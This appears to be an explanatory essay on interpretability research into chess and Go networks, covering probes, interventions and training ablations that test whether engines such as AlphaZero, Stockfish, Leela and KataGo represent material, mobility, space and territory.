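The highest-level concept was Stockfish 8's total score for a position. Early in the network's training, the probes could hardly predict it. Their accuracy began to rise after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps r² was above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards. Accuracy levelled off at about 128,000 steps.

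Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05 per cent of test positions with the largest errors, or about 15 positions. In 12 of these, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to detect this because its search plays out captures before scoring a position, as Shannon recommended. AlphaZero's search doesn't extend captures in this way, so its network has to recognise that a queen is about to be captured. The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's score, but it seems to have picked up some of AlphaZero's own assessment.

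Results for material were mixed and depended on how the researchers measured it. Their simplest measure used the textbook piece values. Probes could predict each side's total at every layer, even from the raw input and before the network had any training. They could predict the difference between the totals only after training, and did so more accurately in deeper layers. The difference is also a simple weighted sum of the input, so the likely reason probes could not predict it from the input is the penalty on their weights. Both totals fall as the players exchange pieces, so a few inputs that show how far the game has gone probably predict either total well. The difference is usually small and depends on every piece on the board, so calculating it from the input would take hundreds of weights. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the trained network stores the difference in a compact form.

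By contrast, r² for Stockfish's own material score, which adjusts the piece values to the position, peaked in an early layer of well-trained networks and then fell sharply. The scores for threats and for imbalance (Stockfish's correction for particular combinations of pieces) followed the same pattern. The network may use this information in the early layers and then discard it, or keep it in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum.

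The two results for material are hard to reconcile, because Stockfish's score and a plain count must agree about most positions. If the plain difference becomes easier to read with depth, the later layers still encode which side has more material. They may have replaced Stockfish's way of valuing the pieces with a different one. This would fit Sadler's impression, from its games, that AlphaZero valued material less than other engines did.

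McGrath and colleagues plot the results for mobility and space in an appendix and give no r² values in the text. In the journal version, they report that r² for mobility rises sharply at around 32,000 training steps, when many other concepts also become readable. After that point in training, accuracy in most of the plots increases through the early layers and stops improving after about layer 10.

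Mobility should take several layers to compute, because each step combines information only from neighbouring squares. McGrath and colleagues found signs of this using non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the network's activations into recurring patterns without being told which concepts to look for. One pattern marked the squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally, and in the first layer it covered moves of at most three squares. Another, in layer 3, appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Mobility and space both depend on such calculations. The researchers caution that interpretations of these patterns need quantitative tests, and they could not explain most of the patterns in later layers.

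A sparse probe may also underestimate how much information about mobility the network contains. McGrath and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a network with one activation for each square, showing whether a player can capture the opponent's queen there. The probe might give weight only to the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest. Mobility should be affected in the same way, because it adds up the possible moves of many pieces all over the board. Stockfish's space score should be less affected, because it covers only 12 squares for each side. In addition, no r² threshold establishes that a concept is present, and a probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept.

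### Which concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation

Since the trunk could hold information about mobility that the value head ignores, McGrath and colleagues ran a second analysis, in which they predicted the value head's output, v, from the concept scores:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept scores, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1, the range of v. This analysis does not use the activations. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each checkpoint, on 100,000 positions. They minimised the average absolute error because minimising squared errors had made the piece values too low.

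McGrath and colleagues first approximated the network's evaluations with a weighted sum of the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the conventional piece values and similar to those Smith's program had reached. Smith built the sum into the program, but McGrath and colleagues used it only in their analysis, so their weights describe an average over many positions rather than a fixed value that the network assigns to every queen.

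The researchers then used six Stockfish scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. With made-up weights of 0.8 for material and 0.2 for mobility, a position one standard deviation ahead in material and level in everything else would have a predicted value of tanh(0.8) = 0.66. Being one standard deviation ahead in mobility as well would raise this to tanh(1.0) = 0.76. If material were level, the same mobility advantage would give a predicted value of tanh(0.2) = 0.20.

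The formula includes both material and mobility scores, so the weight on mobility measures what mobility predicts for a given amount of material. Slater's line did much the same for games with equal material.

According to the preprint, material begins to predict AlphaZero's evaluation at 16,000 training steps. Mobility, threats and king safety follow from 32,000 steps. Space comes late and has a comparatively low weight, and imbalance contributes almost nothing. In an article about the research, ChessBase adds that material becomes less important later in training, as the weight of king safety grows.

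The journal version gives a different account of space. It uses three training runs to estimate the uncertainty of each weight, and finds that the weights on material and space are the first to differ reliably from zero, at 2,000 steps. Those on mobility, threats and king safety do so after 8,000 steps but grow substantially only from 32,000. The two versions are compatible if the weight on space was detectable early but too small to matter much. The network's judgements at 2,000 steps were also very poor, since the training program had only twice replaced the networks that played its practice games since the random start.

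McGrath and colleagues think it natural for a network to learn a basic sense of material before mobility. Material may come first because it is much easier to compute from the input. The order could also reflect playing strength. An advantage predicts results only once a program plays well enough to exploit it, as Smith found with piece values, and exploiting mobility may require better play than exploiting material. The study can't separate these explanations, because mobility becomes detectable by the probes at about the same time as it begins to predict the evaluation.

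AlphaZero's choice of openings also changed in this period. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy head gave all 20 of White's first moves roughly equal probability. Within about 10,000 more steps, it adopted the king's pawn move to e4. The combined probability of four standard replies to e4 rose from 20 to 80 per cent between steps 25,000 and 60,000. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed the concepts of material and mobility to recognise good openings. This is consistent with the number of legal moves White would have on a second turn, which is 30 after e4 but only 19 after the poor opening move f3. But many things changed in the network at the same time, so the timing is weak evidence for mobility in particular. It also depends on the training settings, such as how often the practice games switch to a newer network.

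### Kramnik's view of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, compared checkpoints using 100 games from each of three pairings. He wrote down his impressions before he saw the other results.

The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier version evaluated material crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the later one evaluated material well. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety, because the weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. The 128,000-step version won 52 games and lost eight against the 64,000-step version. The journal version of the paper lists 20 draws, which leaves 20 games unaccounted for. Kramnik found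 the 128,000-step version better still at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended and won with the extra material.

Kramnik's impressions support the finding that the network learns about material first and king safety later. They are less useful for mobility and space, because his published comments mention neither. The journal version links his comments to "issues around mobility (king safety, attack, and defense)", but that is a much broader idea than Stockfish's mobility score.

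Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play, in which advantages such as space and mobility can take many moves to pay off. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the researchers had the checkpoints play 1,000 games from each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123 points. The researchers call the slightly larger gains in sharp openings circumstantial evidence for Kramnik's view.

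### Stockfish's network

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, applied both kinds of analysis to Stockfish 14.1. This version still had the hand-written evaluation alongside the neural network, so they could compare the two on the same positions. They sampled 100,000 positions from data generated by Leela Chess Zero.

Their probes used ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. This shrinks the weights without forcing most of them to zero, so the probe can draw on many activations at once. They probed the network's input and first hidden layer, and compared the results. They went no deeper because the later part of the network consists of eight sub-networks, and Stockfish chooses one according to the number of pieces on the board.

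Every concept, including mobility, was easier to predict after the first layer than from the input. Stockfish's network has no policy head, so it evidently does not need training in move prediction to make mobility easier to read. Material was well represented at every stage of the game. The gains in accuracy ranged from almost nothing for space to a more than fourfold increase for "winnable", a correction for endgames that are hard to win. Space may have gained so little because the network has little use for Stockfish's version of it. Alternatively, the first layer may have had little to add, since much of the space score depends on pawn positions, which a weighted sum can partly read from the input.

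To see which concepts were associated with the final evaluation, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a weighted sum of the 13 hand-written terms to each evaluation function and estimated each term's Shapley value, which is the average amount the term adds to r² across every possible order of adding the terms. Suppose material alone gives an r² of 0.60, mobility alone gives 0.20, and both together give 0.65. Mobility adds 0.20 if added first and 0.05 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.125. Material's Shapley value is 0.525, and the two values add up to 0.65, the r² of the full model.

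| Term | Neural network | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| The other ten terms | 0.312 | 0.384 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The right-hand total is 1 because the hand-written evaluation is the sum of these terms. For the network, the values imply that the terms explain about 75 per cent of the variation in its evaluations. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which gives a figure of less than 50 per cent. With either figure, the old formula does not account for a substantial part of what the network computes.

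Mobility's value is 0.023 in the network and 0.035 in the hand-written function, which certainly counts mobility, so a value this low doesn't show that the network ignores it. Differences in material account for most of the variation in a broad sample of positions, which leaves little for other terms to explain. Mobility could still decide between two moves that keep material level. Mobility accounts for about 3 per cent of what the 13 terms explain together in the network, and 3.5 per cent in the hand-written function. Material accounts for 55 and 57 per cent, so the two functions differ much less in these shares than in the raw values. Space's share falls from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent.

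A term can have a low score even if the network has learned the concept behind it. King safety, for example, had a Shapley value of 0.019 in the network, compared with 0.086 in the hand-written function. But when Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions in which the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, the network often evaluated attacks on the king more accurately. It seems to have learned a different measure of king safety from the one Stockfish's developers wrote, and the same could be true of space.

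Stockfish's network has mixed origins, so some agreement with the hand-written terms is not surprising. AlphaZero is better evidence that a network can learn such concepts without human help. But in both studies, material predicts the evaluation much better than mobility or space does, and Stockfish's space term matters little.

### Other chess networks

Outside researchers can't check the AlphaZero results directly, because DeepMind has not released the network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated the probing on 12 checkpoints of Leela Chess Zero, whose networks have almost the same design as AlphaZero's. They tested eight yes-or-no concepts and a set of random labels, and got very similar results. One of the concepts was whether the player had more pieces than the opponent, which supports the finding for material,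 but they did not test mobility or space.

Later studies have used transformers, a newer type of network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probes all 18 layers of a transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level, looking for directions in the activations that separate positions with a concept from positions without it. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 172 yes-or-no concepts for a transformer that imitates players of different strengths, and 128 of them record which squares each side controls. Square control involves only facts about the board, while Stockfish's terms combine such facts with a judgement of how much they matter. When a probe fails to predict a Stockfish term, the network might not represent the facts or might weigh them differently. Probing for square control avoids this ambiguity, but it doesn't show how much the network values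 that control.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations from each layer of a 15-layer Leela transformer directly to the policy head, to see which moves the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured simple captures, a middle layer favoured checks, and only the final output gave the correct knight sacrifice. They also measured which of Stockfish's concepts each layer's choices favoured across many positions, and found that the choices from later layers increasingly favoured safety over aggression.

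The same method gave an Elo rating of 1082 after 11 layers and 2268 after all 15, so the last four layers added more than half of the rating. The method may exaggerate this gain, because the policy head was trained on the final layer's activations. In AlphaZero, however, probe accuracy for most human concepts stopped improving halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute features missing from their list of concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches for concepts that human players don't yet have.

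## Whether the networks use what probes can read

If a probe can predict mobility from AlphaZero's activations, the activations contain information about mobility. Two stronger claims need further evidence. The first is that the network computes mobility, meaning that training has produced something like a mobility score inside it. The second is that the network's choices depend on that score, so changing it would change the move or the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues compared the trained network with its raw input and with an untrained network, which gives some evidence about what the network computes. To find out what its choices depend on, researchers have to change something and see how the output changes.

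The formula that McGrath and colleagues fitted to the value head's output shows that high mobility and high evaluations tend to occur in the same positions, but it doesn't establish that the network uses mobility to evaluate them. A network that evaluated only attacking chances would produce the same pattern if active pieces usually bring attacking chances.

### How a probe can mislead

A probe cannot easily separate correlated concepts. Slater's measures of space and mobility, for example, had a correlation of 0.83. If a network's activations contained only his mobility measure, a linear probe for space could still reach an r² of 0.83² = 0.69 on similar positions, even though the network had never computed space. Training probes on random numbers, as McGrath and colleagues did, doesn't detect this problem, because random numbers aren't correlated with anything in the network.

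The concept scores also contain an engine's judgement, which in the AlphaZero study was Stockfish's. The probe's largest errors in that study came mostly in positions where White could take Black's queen, and they suggested that the probe had picked up AlphaZero's own assessment instead. In most positions nobody is about to lose a queen, so the two assessments will be closer, and a high average r² cannot show which of them the activations contain. Disagreements over mobility or space would be harder to spot, because they would seldom be as large as the value of a queen.

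Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A powerful probe may calculate the concept itself, but a simple one may miss information that the network has. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) demonstrates the second problem with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. The autoencoder reduced the 768 numbers describing a chess position to 32 and rebuilt the position almost perfectly. Late in training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen. But probes on the rebuilt position, which was rebuilt from those 32 numbers alone, showed no such decline, so the information must still have been there. A probe made from a small neural network detected it more accurately.

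This makes it risky to conclude anything from a fall in a probe's accuracy. In AlphaZero, r² for Stockfish's material score peaked in an early layer and then dropped. The autoencoder shows that r² can drop like this without any loss of information, and the sparsity penalty on McGrath and colleagues' probes could only make the problem worse.

### Chess with shuffled pieces

If a network recognises a concept in general, a probe for it should also work in unfamiliar kinds of position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tests this with Chess960, a variant that makes memorised openings useless by shuffling the back-rank pieces before the game. The transformer in the study plays ordinary chess at a rating of about 2750 but plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level.

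The study covers six concepts: control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, pawn advances on each wing, knight outposts, and open files and diagonals. Experts labelled 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions for every concept. The detailed results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6 across the three types of probe, although the abstract gives the fall as 10 to 20 per cent. For knight outposts, a sparse probe's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent.

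The paper concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding, but the probes could also explain the worse results in Chess960. A probe trained on ordinary chess can learn to detect anything that usually accompanies a knight outpost, such as the pawn structures of familiar openings. It would then do worse in Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well in both games. Training the probes on Chess960 positions gave mixed results, and 240 positions are very few for training probes.

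None of the six concepts is material, mobility or space, though control of the centre is close to space. Its accuracy fell the least with all three types of probe, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. It also had the lowest accuracy in ordinary chess, so this is only weak evidence that the network recognises central control more generally than the other concepts. The study did not change anything inside the network, so it cannot show whether any of the six concepts affects the network's moves.

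### Patterns in Hex

Another approach is to test whether a program can act on a concept. In 2022, Lovering, Forde and colleagues combined such tests with probing in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, which studied an AlphaZero-type program that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two edges of the board with an unbroken chain wins. Pieces are never captured. Players learn patterns such as the bridge, in which either of two empty cells would connect two of a player's pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other.

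Lovering and colleagues studied nine patterns on a 9-by-9 board. For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without, and trained linear probes on every layer of the network. As a control, they rearranged the cells of each board in a fixed random order and trained new probes on the scrambled boards. They then subtracted the new probes' accuracy from the original probes' accuracy. Scrambling preserves the information about which cells are full but destroys the patterns, so a probe that succeeded only through its own capacity should do about as well on the scrambled boards.

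To test the program's play, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards for each pattern. Seven patterns help a player connect pieces or stop the opponent from doing so, and on these boards the program won if it responded correctly and lost if it didn't. The other two mark cells that a player should leave alone, including "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. By the end of training, the program used all seven connecting patterns to win, but it still made useless moves in 25 per cent of the tests with cells to avoid. The probes were also less accurate for these two patterns. The researchers suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change who wins.

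The program's play started to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Its tree search also began passing the tests before the policy head did on its own. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds a pattern first and the network learns it later, through training to match the search's results. A program can therefore act on a concept that its network doesn't yet represent, so good play by the whole program is not enough to show that the network uses the concept.

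Lovering and colleagues note that the program might also pass many of the tests just by blocking a chain that is about to win. They did not test whether failing to recognise a pattern caused the program to misplay it. Their results provide little evidence about material or mobility, since Hex has no captures and both players can fill any empty cell. But combining scrambled controls with tests of play would be useful in chess too.

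### Training without a concept

Pálsson and Björnsson's 2024 study includes the most direct test of material. They trained one version of Stockfish 15.1's network on a full set of positions, and six others on sets that left out every position with a particular feature. To remove a queen advantage, for example, they left out every position in which only one side had a queen. Each of these six then played 9,000 games against the version trained on the full set.

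| Positions missing from training | Score against the full version (%) | Elo points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5 | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9 | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6 | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7 | 1.8 |

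The last result is within the margin of error, as Pálsson and Björnsson expected, because they designed that feature to be irrelevant. They also estimated each network's piece values, using a method like that of McGrath and colleagues. The network trained without one-sided queens valued a queen at about half a pawn less than the full version did. A loss of 31.6 points seems small for a piece as important as the queen. Stockfish's search may have partly compensated, since it looked at least 14 moves deep and could often find how an extra queen would win more material.

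Probe accuracy was a poor guide to these differences. The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair with nearly the same accuracy, although leaving the bishop pair out of training caused twice the Elo loss. Across the six features, the correlation between probe accuracy and Elo loss was 0.68 to 0.73, depending on the type of probe. With so few features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. The drop in probe accuracy when a feature was left out of training was a better guide, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.92.

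These results show that what a network learns about material affects how well the engine plays. But Pálsson and Björnsson changed the training data rather than a representation inside a finished network, and they acknowledge that removing positions may also have removed other useful information. The method would be hard to apply to mobility, because every position involves some mobility. Researchers could discard positions in which one side has much more mobility than the other, but in many of those, that side would also have more material.

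### Interfering with look-ahead

A more precise method is to change a trained network's activations while it processes a position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* to test whether a Leela Chess Zero transformer considers future moves when it runs without tree search. Sandmann and colleagues described and repeated the experiments.

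The positions come from puzzles with one clearly best line, and in each a weaker network gives the correct first move a probability below 5 per cent. The researchers make a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that ruins the solution for Leela but hardly affects the weaker network. They run Leela on both positions, then run it on the original again, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They can do this because Leela's transformer has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. If the correct move becomes much less likely, its probability depended on information held at that square.

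One important square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations in the middle layers had an unusually large effect. A component in a later layer carries information from this square to the square where the first move lands. The component has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links between pairs of squares, and cutting only the link between these two made the correct move much less likely. Probes could also predict the player's second move. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the work, their probes did so with up to 90 per cent accuracy, well above probes on an untrained network.

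Probes can decode look-ahead information, training produces it, and the network's choice of move depends on it. The evidence for mobility and space does not include interventions that test for this dependence. Look-ahead also differs from a preference for mobility because it concerns particular future moves.

### When the answer does not reach the output

Sandmann and colleagues found that a network can compute a solution and still choose another move. They searched about 900,000 puzzles for cases where the correct first move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They called these "forgotten puzzles" and found 8,648 that met their other conditions.

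Look-ahead still worked in these positions. In 2,068 of the puzzles, replacing activations showed look-ahead, and the correct move was still the top choice at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the single link described above removed that move from the top in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent for cutting the other 4,095 links in the same component.

The final output usually replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution required the player to give up material at some point. This suggests that the last layers may favour keeping material, but a sacrifice is also risky in other ways, for instance because it can expose the king. To see what the layers favoured, Sandmann and colleagues used the following measure for each Stockfish concept c:

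Δc = Σₘ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move m when the researchers connect that layer directly to the policy head. Suppose a position has two moves, a quiet move that raises the player's king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and a sacrifice that lowers it by 30. A layer that gives the quiet move 30 per cent and the sacrifice 70 per cent has Δc = 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 30 = −15. A layer that gives them 80 and 20 per cent has Δc = 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = +10. Sandmann and colleagues used Δc to measure the shift towards safety in the later layers.

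The measure describes the effects of the moves that a layer favours. It doesn't show that the network stores a score for king safety, or that it favours moves because they affect king safety. Material is especially unclear because a player's move can raise their material lead only by capturing or promoting, so a high Δc for material mostly means that the layer favours captures. Sandmann and colleagues also calculated the measure for mobility and space, where the same difficulty applies. Many good moves bring a piece to a better square and so increase its mobility, whatever caused the network to choose them.

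They then tried to reverse the shift. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction of change in activations that would most increase Δc in the final output, averaged over 10,000 ordinary positions. They added or subtracted a multiple of this direction at every square. The best result came from a change at layer 13 that made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. With one fixed setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped much less.

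The experiment is fairly good evidence that a general tendency towards safe play contributes to the errors. The direction for threats might simply favour captures, checks and sacrifices, which are common in puzzles, and Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts linked more closely to these types of move did tend to work better. But three of their four safety concepts worked better than that link would predict. Training on these positions would not have taught Leela these errors, because the search that provides its training targets gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of the visits. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct a tendency that usually helps.

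Sandmann and colleagues repeated the intervention with the other Stockfish concepts, including material, mobility and space. Some of these also raised the share of puzzles solved above the level for random directions, but by less than the safety concepts did. This does not supply the missing test for mobility, because the intervention starts from the network's output. Even if the network has no representation of mobility, some change in the activations will make moves that gain mobility more likely. For instance, a direction that favoured queen moves might do this. The number of puzzles solved is also weak evidence of how much the network normally relies on mobility.

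### Changing what the network detects

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the computation of a newer Leela network by training substitutes for its layers. The substitutes use only a few "features" at a time, each of which tends to respond to one thing on the board. Some features track how pieces move. One is active on squares that the player's knight can reach. Every active square that they checked was within the knight's reach, but the feature was active on only 61 per cent of the squares the knight could reach, perhaps because other features cover the rest.

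To test a feature, Lin and colleagues change the network's activations h as follows:

h′ = h + α(aW)

Here, a is how active the feature is, W is the direction it writes into the network, and α sets the size of the change. Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution.

Their main example is a position in which White can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 cannot defend the pawn because a knight on g7 is in the way. The network gave the mating move a probability of only 28.75 per cent and slightly preferred a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues made four changes:

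| Change inside the network | Probability of the mating move (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75 |
| Block information from the bishop's square to h7 in three features | 23.35 |
| Subtract twice the contribution of those features | 0.7 |
| Copy the signal for "the enemy rook defends this square" to h7 | 9.32 |
| Remove the signal for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6 |

The first and third changes have the effects we would expect if the network used information about which squares the bishop and the rook control. Blocking the bishop's information may have only a small effect because other features carry it too, as Lin and colleagues suggest. Subtracting twice the contribution provides less convincing evidence. It may produce activations that never occur in a real position, so part of the fall could come from general disruption to the network.

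The pawn on g2 is the strangest case, since it has no obvious connection with the mate. Taking it off the board raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 per cent, almost the same as removing the signal, which suggests that the intervention worked as intended. Lin and colleagues trace the effect to features for queen exchanges and for threats to White's own king, and conclude that the network overvalues defence here. But changing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the mating move's probability by only 3.62 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. The pawn also mattered because of where it stood, so this is not a material effect in the usual sense, in which a pawn is worth the same on any square.

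The network's choice changed when Lin and colleagues altered its information about which single squares the pieces could reach or control. This is the closest evidence for mobility and space, since both depend on that information. However, the network needs the same information simply to find a checkmate. A network that preferred mobility would favour having more squares available even when none of them led to anything specific. The main example is also a single position, chosen because it makes the computation easy to follow.

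Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 features that most affected each of the network's top two moves. In ordinary positions, only 7 per cent of the features in either set were in both. If the policy head chose mainly by comparing how much mobility each move would produce, one might expect the two moves to depend on more of the same features. This evidence is indirect, though, and doesn't apply to the value head, which judges the position as a whole.

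Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used a coarser method on Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of whatever strength is specified in its input. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He repeated this at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings. The increase was smaller for quiet moves and blunders.

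These forks win a queen, but removing a head doesn't show whether it provided information about material, the check or something else. The result is more useful as a warning that a probe's results at one strength setting may not hold at another, because the layers that matter for a move can change with that setting alone.

### The missing test for mobility and space

None of these studies changed a network's representation of a side's total mobility or space and measured the effect on the network's moves. Those that intervened on other representations measured the policy head's choice of move, but a general preference for mobility should show most clearly in the value head's evaluation.

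A better test would start with positions in which material is level. Researchers could train a probe to find a direction in the activations that predicts mobility but not threats or king safety, move the activations along it, and measure the change in the value head's output. They would need to compare this change with the effect of random changes of the same size, and use further probes to check that the network's information about material had stayed the same. If the evaluation rose with mobility, this would be good evidence that the evaluation depended on mobility. If it did not rise, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network might represent mobility in a way the probe missed.

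## How Go networks judge territory, influence and safety

Mobility is little help in judging a Go position, because both players can use almost all the same empty points. After 100 moves without a capture, each player has about 261 legal moves, regardless of who is winning. Territory, influence and whether groups of stones are safe from capture are better signs of control.

Territory and influence both depend on safety. A surrounded group can survive if it contains two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent has to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone in one eye has no liberties while the other is open, so it can't stay on the board. Players call a group alive if it can't be captured and dead if it can't avoid capture. A wall of stones has little influence if it is about to be captured. Losing a large group also changes the score a lot, because under the rules DeepMind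 used, each point that changes from White's to Black's moves the difference between their scores by two. If Black captures 40 White stones and keeps the area, the difference moves by 80 points.

### Winning and winning by more

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned first from human games and then from self-play. Its value network predicted which side would win and ignored the margin, as AlphaZero's value head later did. Ignoring the margin can change which move looks best. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while another wins by 20 points 85 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by 20. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the moves are worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so the program should play the first. A program that maximized its average margin would play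 the second, which gains 14 points on average compared with 0.45 for the first.

In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf describes AlphaGo as a program that optimised its chance of winning, not its margin. The professional Go player Michael Redmond noticed the effect when he reviewed games that AlphaGo had played against itself. The winning side often gave away points in the endgame, without ever losing the game as a result. A lead of 2.5 points might shrink to half a point over the last 20 moves.

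AlphaGo may sometimes have traded points for safety, but some of the moves that gave up points don't seem to have made the win any safer. Indifference explains those moves better. If every sensible move wins almost certainly, they all have values close to +1, and small errors in the estimates can decide which one AlphaGo plays. Such positions are a good test of whether a program values territory for its own sake, because it can take the extra points without risking the win, and AlphaGo often didn't take them. However, the evidence is only a commentator's impression of selected games, not a count over many games.

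The margin also had little effect on AlphaGo's play when it was losing. In the fourth game against Lee, the only one it lost, its play became much worse once its chance of winning fell. Kierulf points to moves 87 and 161, which lost points or future opportunities by making threats that Lee could easily answer. A program built to lose by as little as possible would have had a reason to avoid them.

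DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes how the program traded territory for influence and influence for territory. In one game, AlphaGo had little secure territory and its opponent held three corners, but AlphaGo's stones had influence across the whole board. In another, it placed six stones along the second line from the edge, which a Go proverb associates with defeat. These moves gained only four points of territory and gave White strength and influence, but they also kept White's groups apart. AlphaGo then wore down White's influence and won. DeepMind concludes that the value of influence depends entirely on context. This is a company's account of games it selected, and it describes how AlphaGo played, not what its network contained. But it is consistent with the endgames, in which AlphaGo gave up territory it didn't need.

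### How KataGo learns about territory

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source engine that learns from self-play as AlphaZero does. Its network also learns to predict who owned each point at the end of the game and what the final score was, which gives it more detailed feedback than the result alone. If Black loses because one corner dies, the result doesn't show that the corner was the problem, but the errors in the network's ownership predictions are concentrated there.

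For ownership, Wu adds this term to the quantity that training reduces:

−w Σₗ Σₚ o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

Here o(l, p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it, and ô(l, p) is the network's prediction. Suppose the network gives Black a 90 per cent chance of owning a point. Before weighting, the point contributes −log 0.9 = 0.11 if Black ends up owning it and −log 0.1 = 2.30, about 22 times as much, if White does. The weight w is 1.5 divided by the number of points on the board, so the weights add up to 1.5, the same as the weight on predicting the winner. The network also assigns a probability to every possible final score difference. Two more terms penalise it for giving the true difference a low probability and for putting too much probability far from it.

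To measure how much this helped, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one improvement at a time. The full version reached a rating of 1329. Without the ownership and score predictions, it reached 1139, the largest drop among the six improvements tested. The full version reached that lower rating with only about 60 per cent as much training. The predictions still helped once the networks were roughly as strong as human professionals.

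Wu also gave the network information about safety. Its input marks stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder (a chain of forced capture threats), and areas that would stay safe even if the opponent could move repeatedly. Leaving out these and a few other Go-specific aids reduced the rating to 1168. We therefore can't learn much from KataGo about whether a network would discover territory from game results alone. Wu's experiment shows that learning to predict territory makes it easier to learn to win, as we would expect if territory is a useful means to winning.

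KataGo's ownership output forecasts who will own each point, but KataGo doesn't use it to choose moves, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Ownership training affects play only through the trunk, which the other outputs share, so the output isn't a direct measure of how KataGo values territory. It also doesn't measure how much a point matters. A value near zero may mean that neither side has much influence in an area or that both have a lot.

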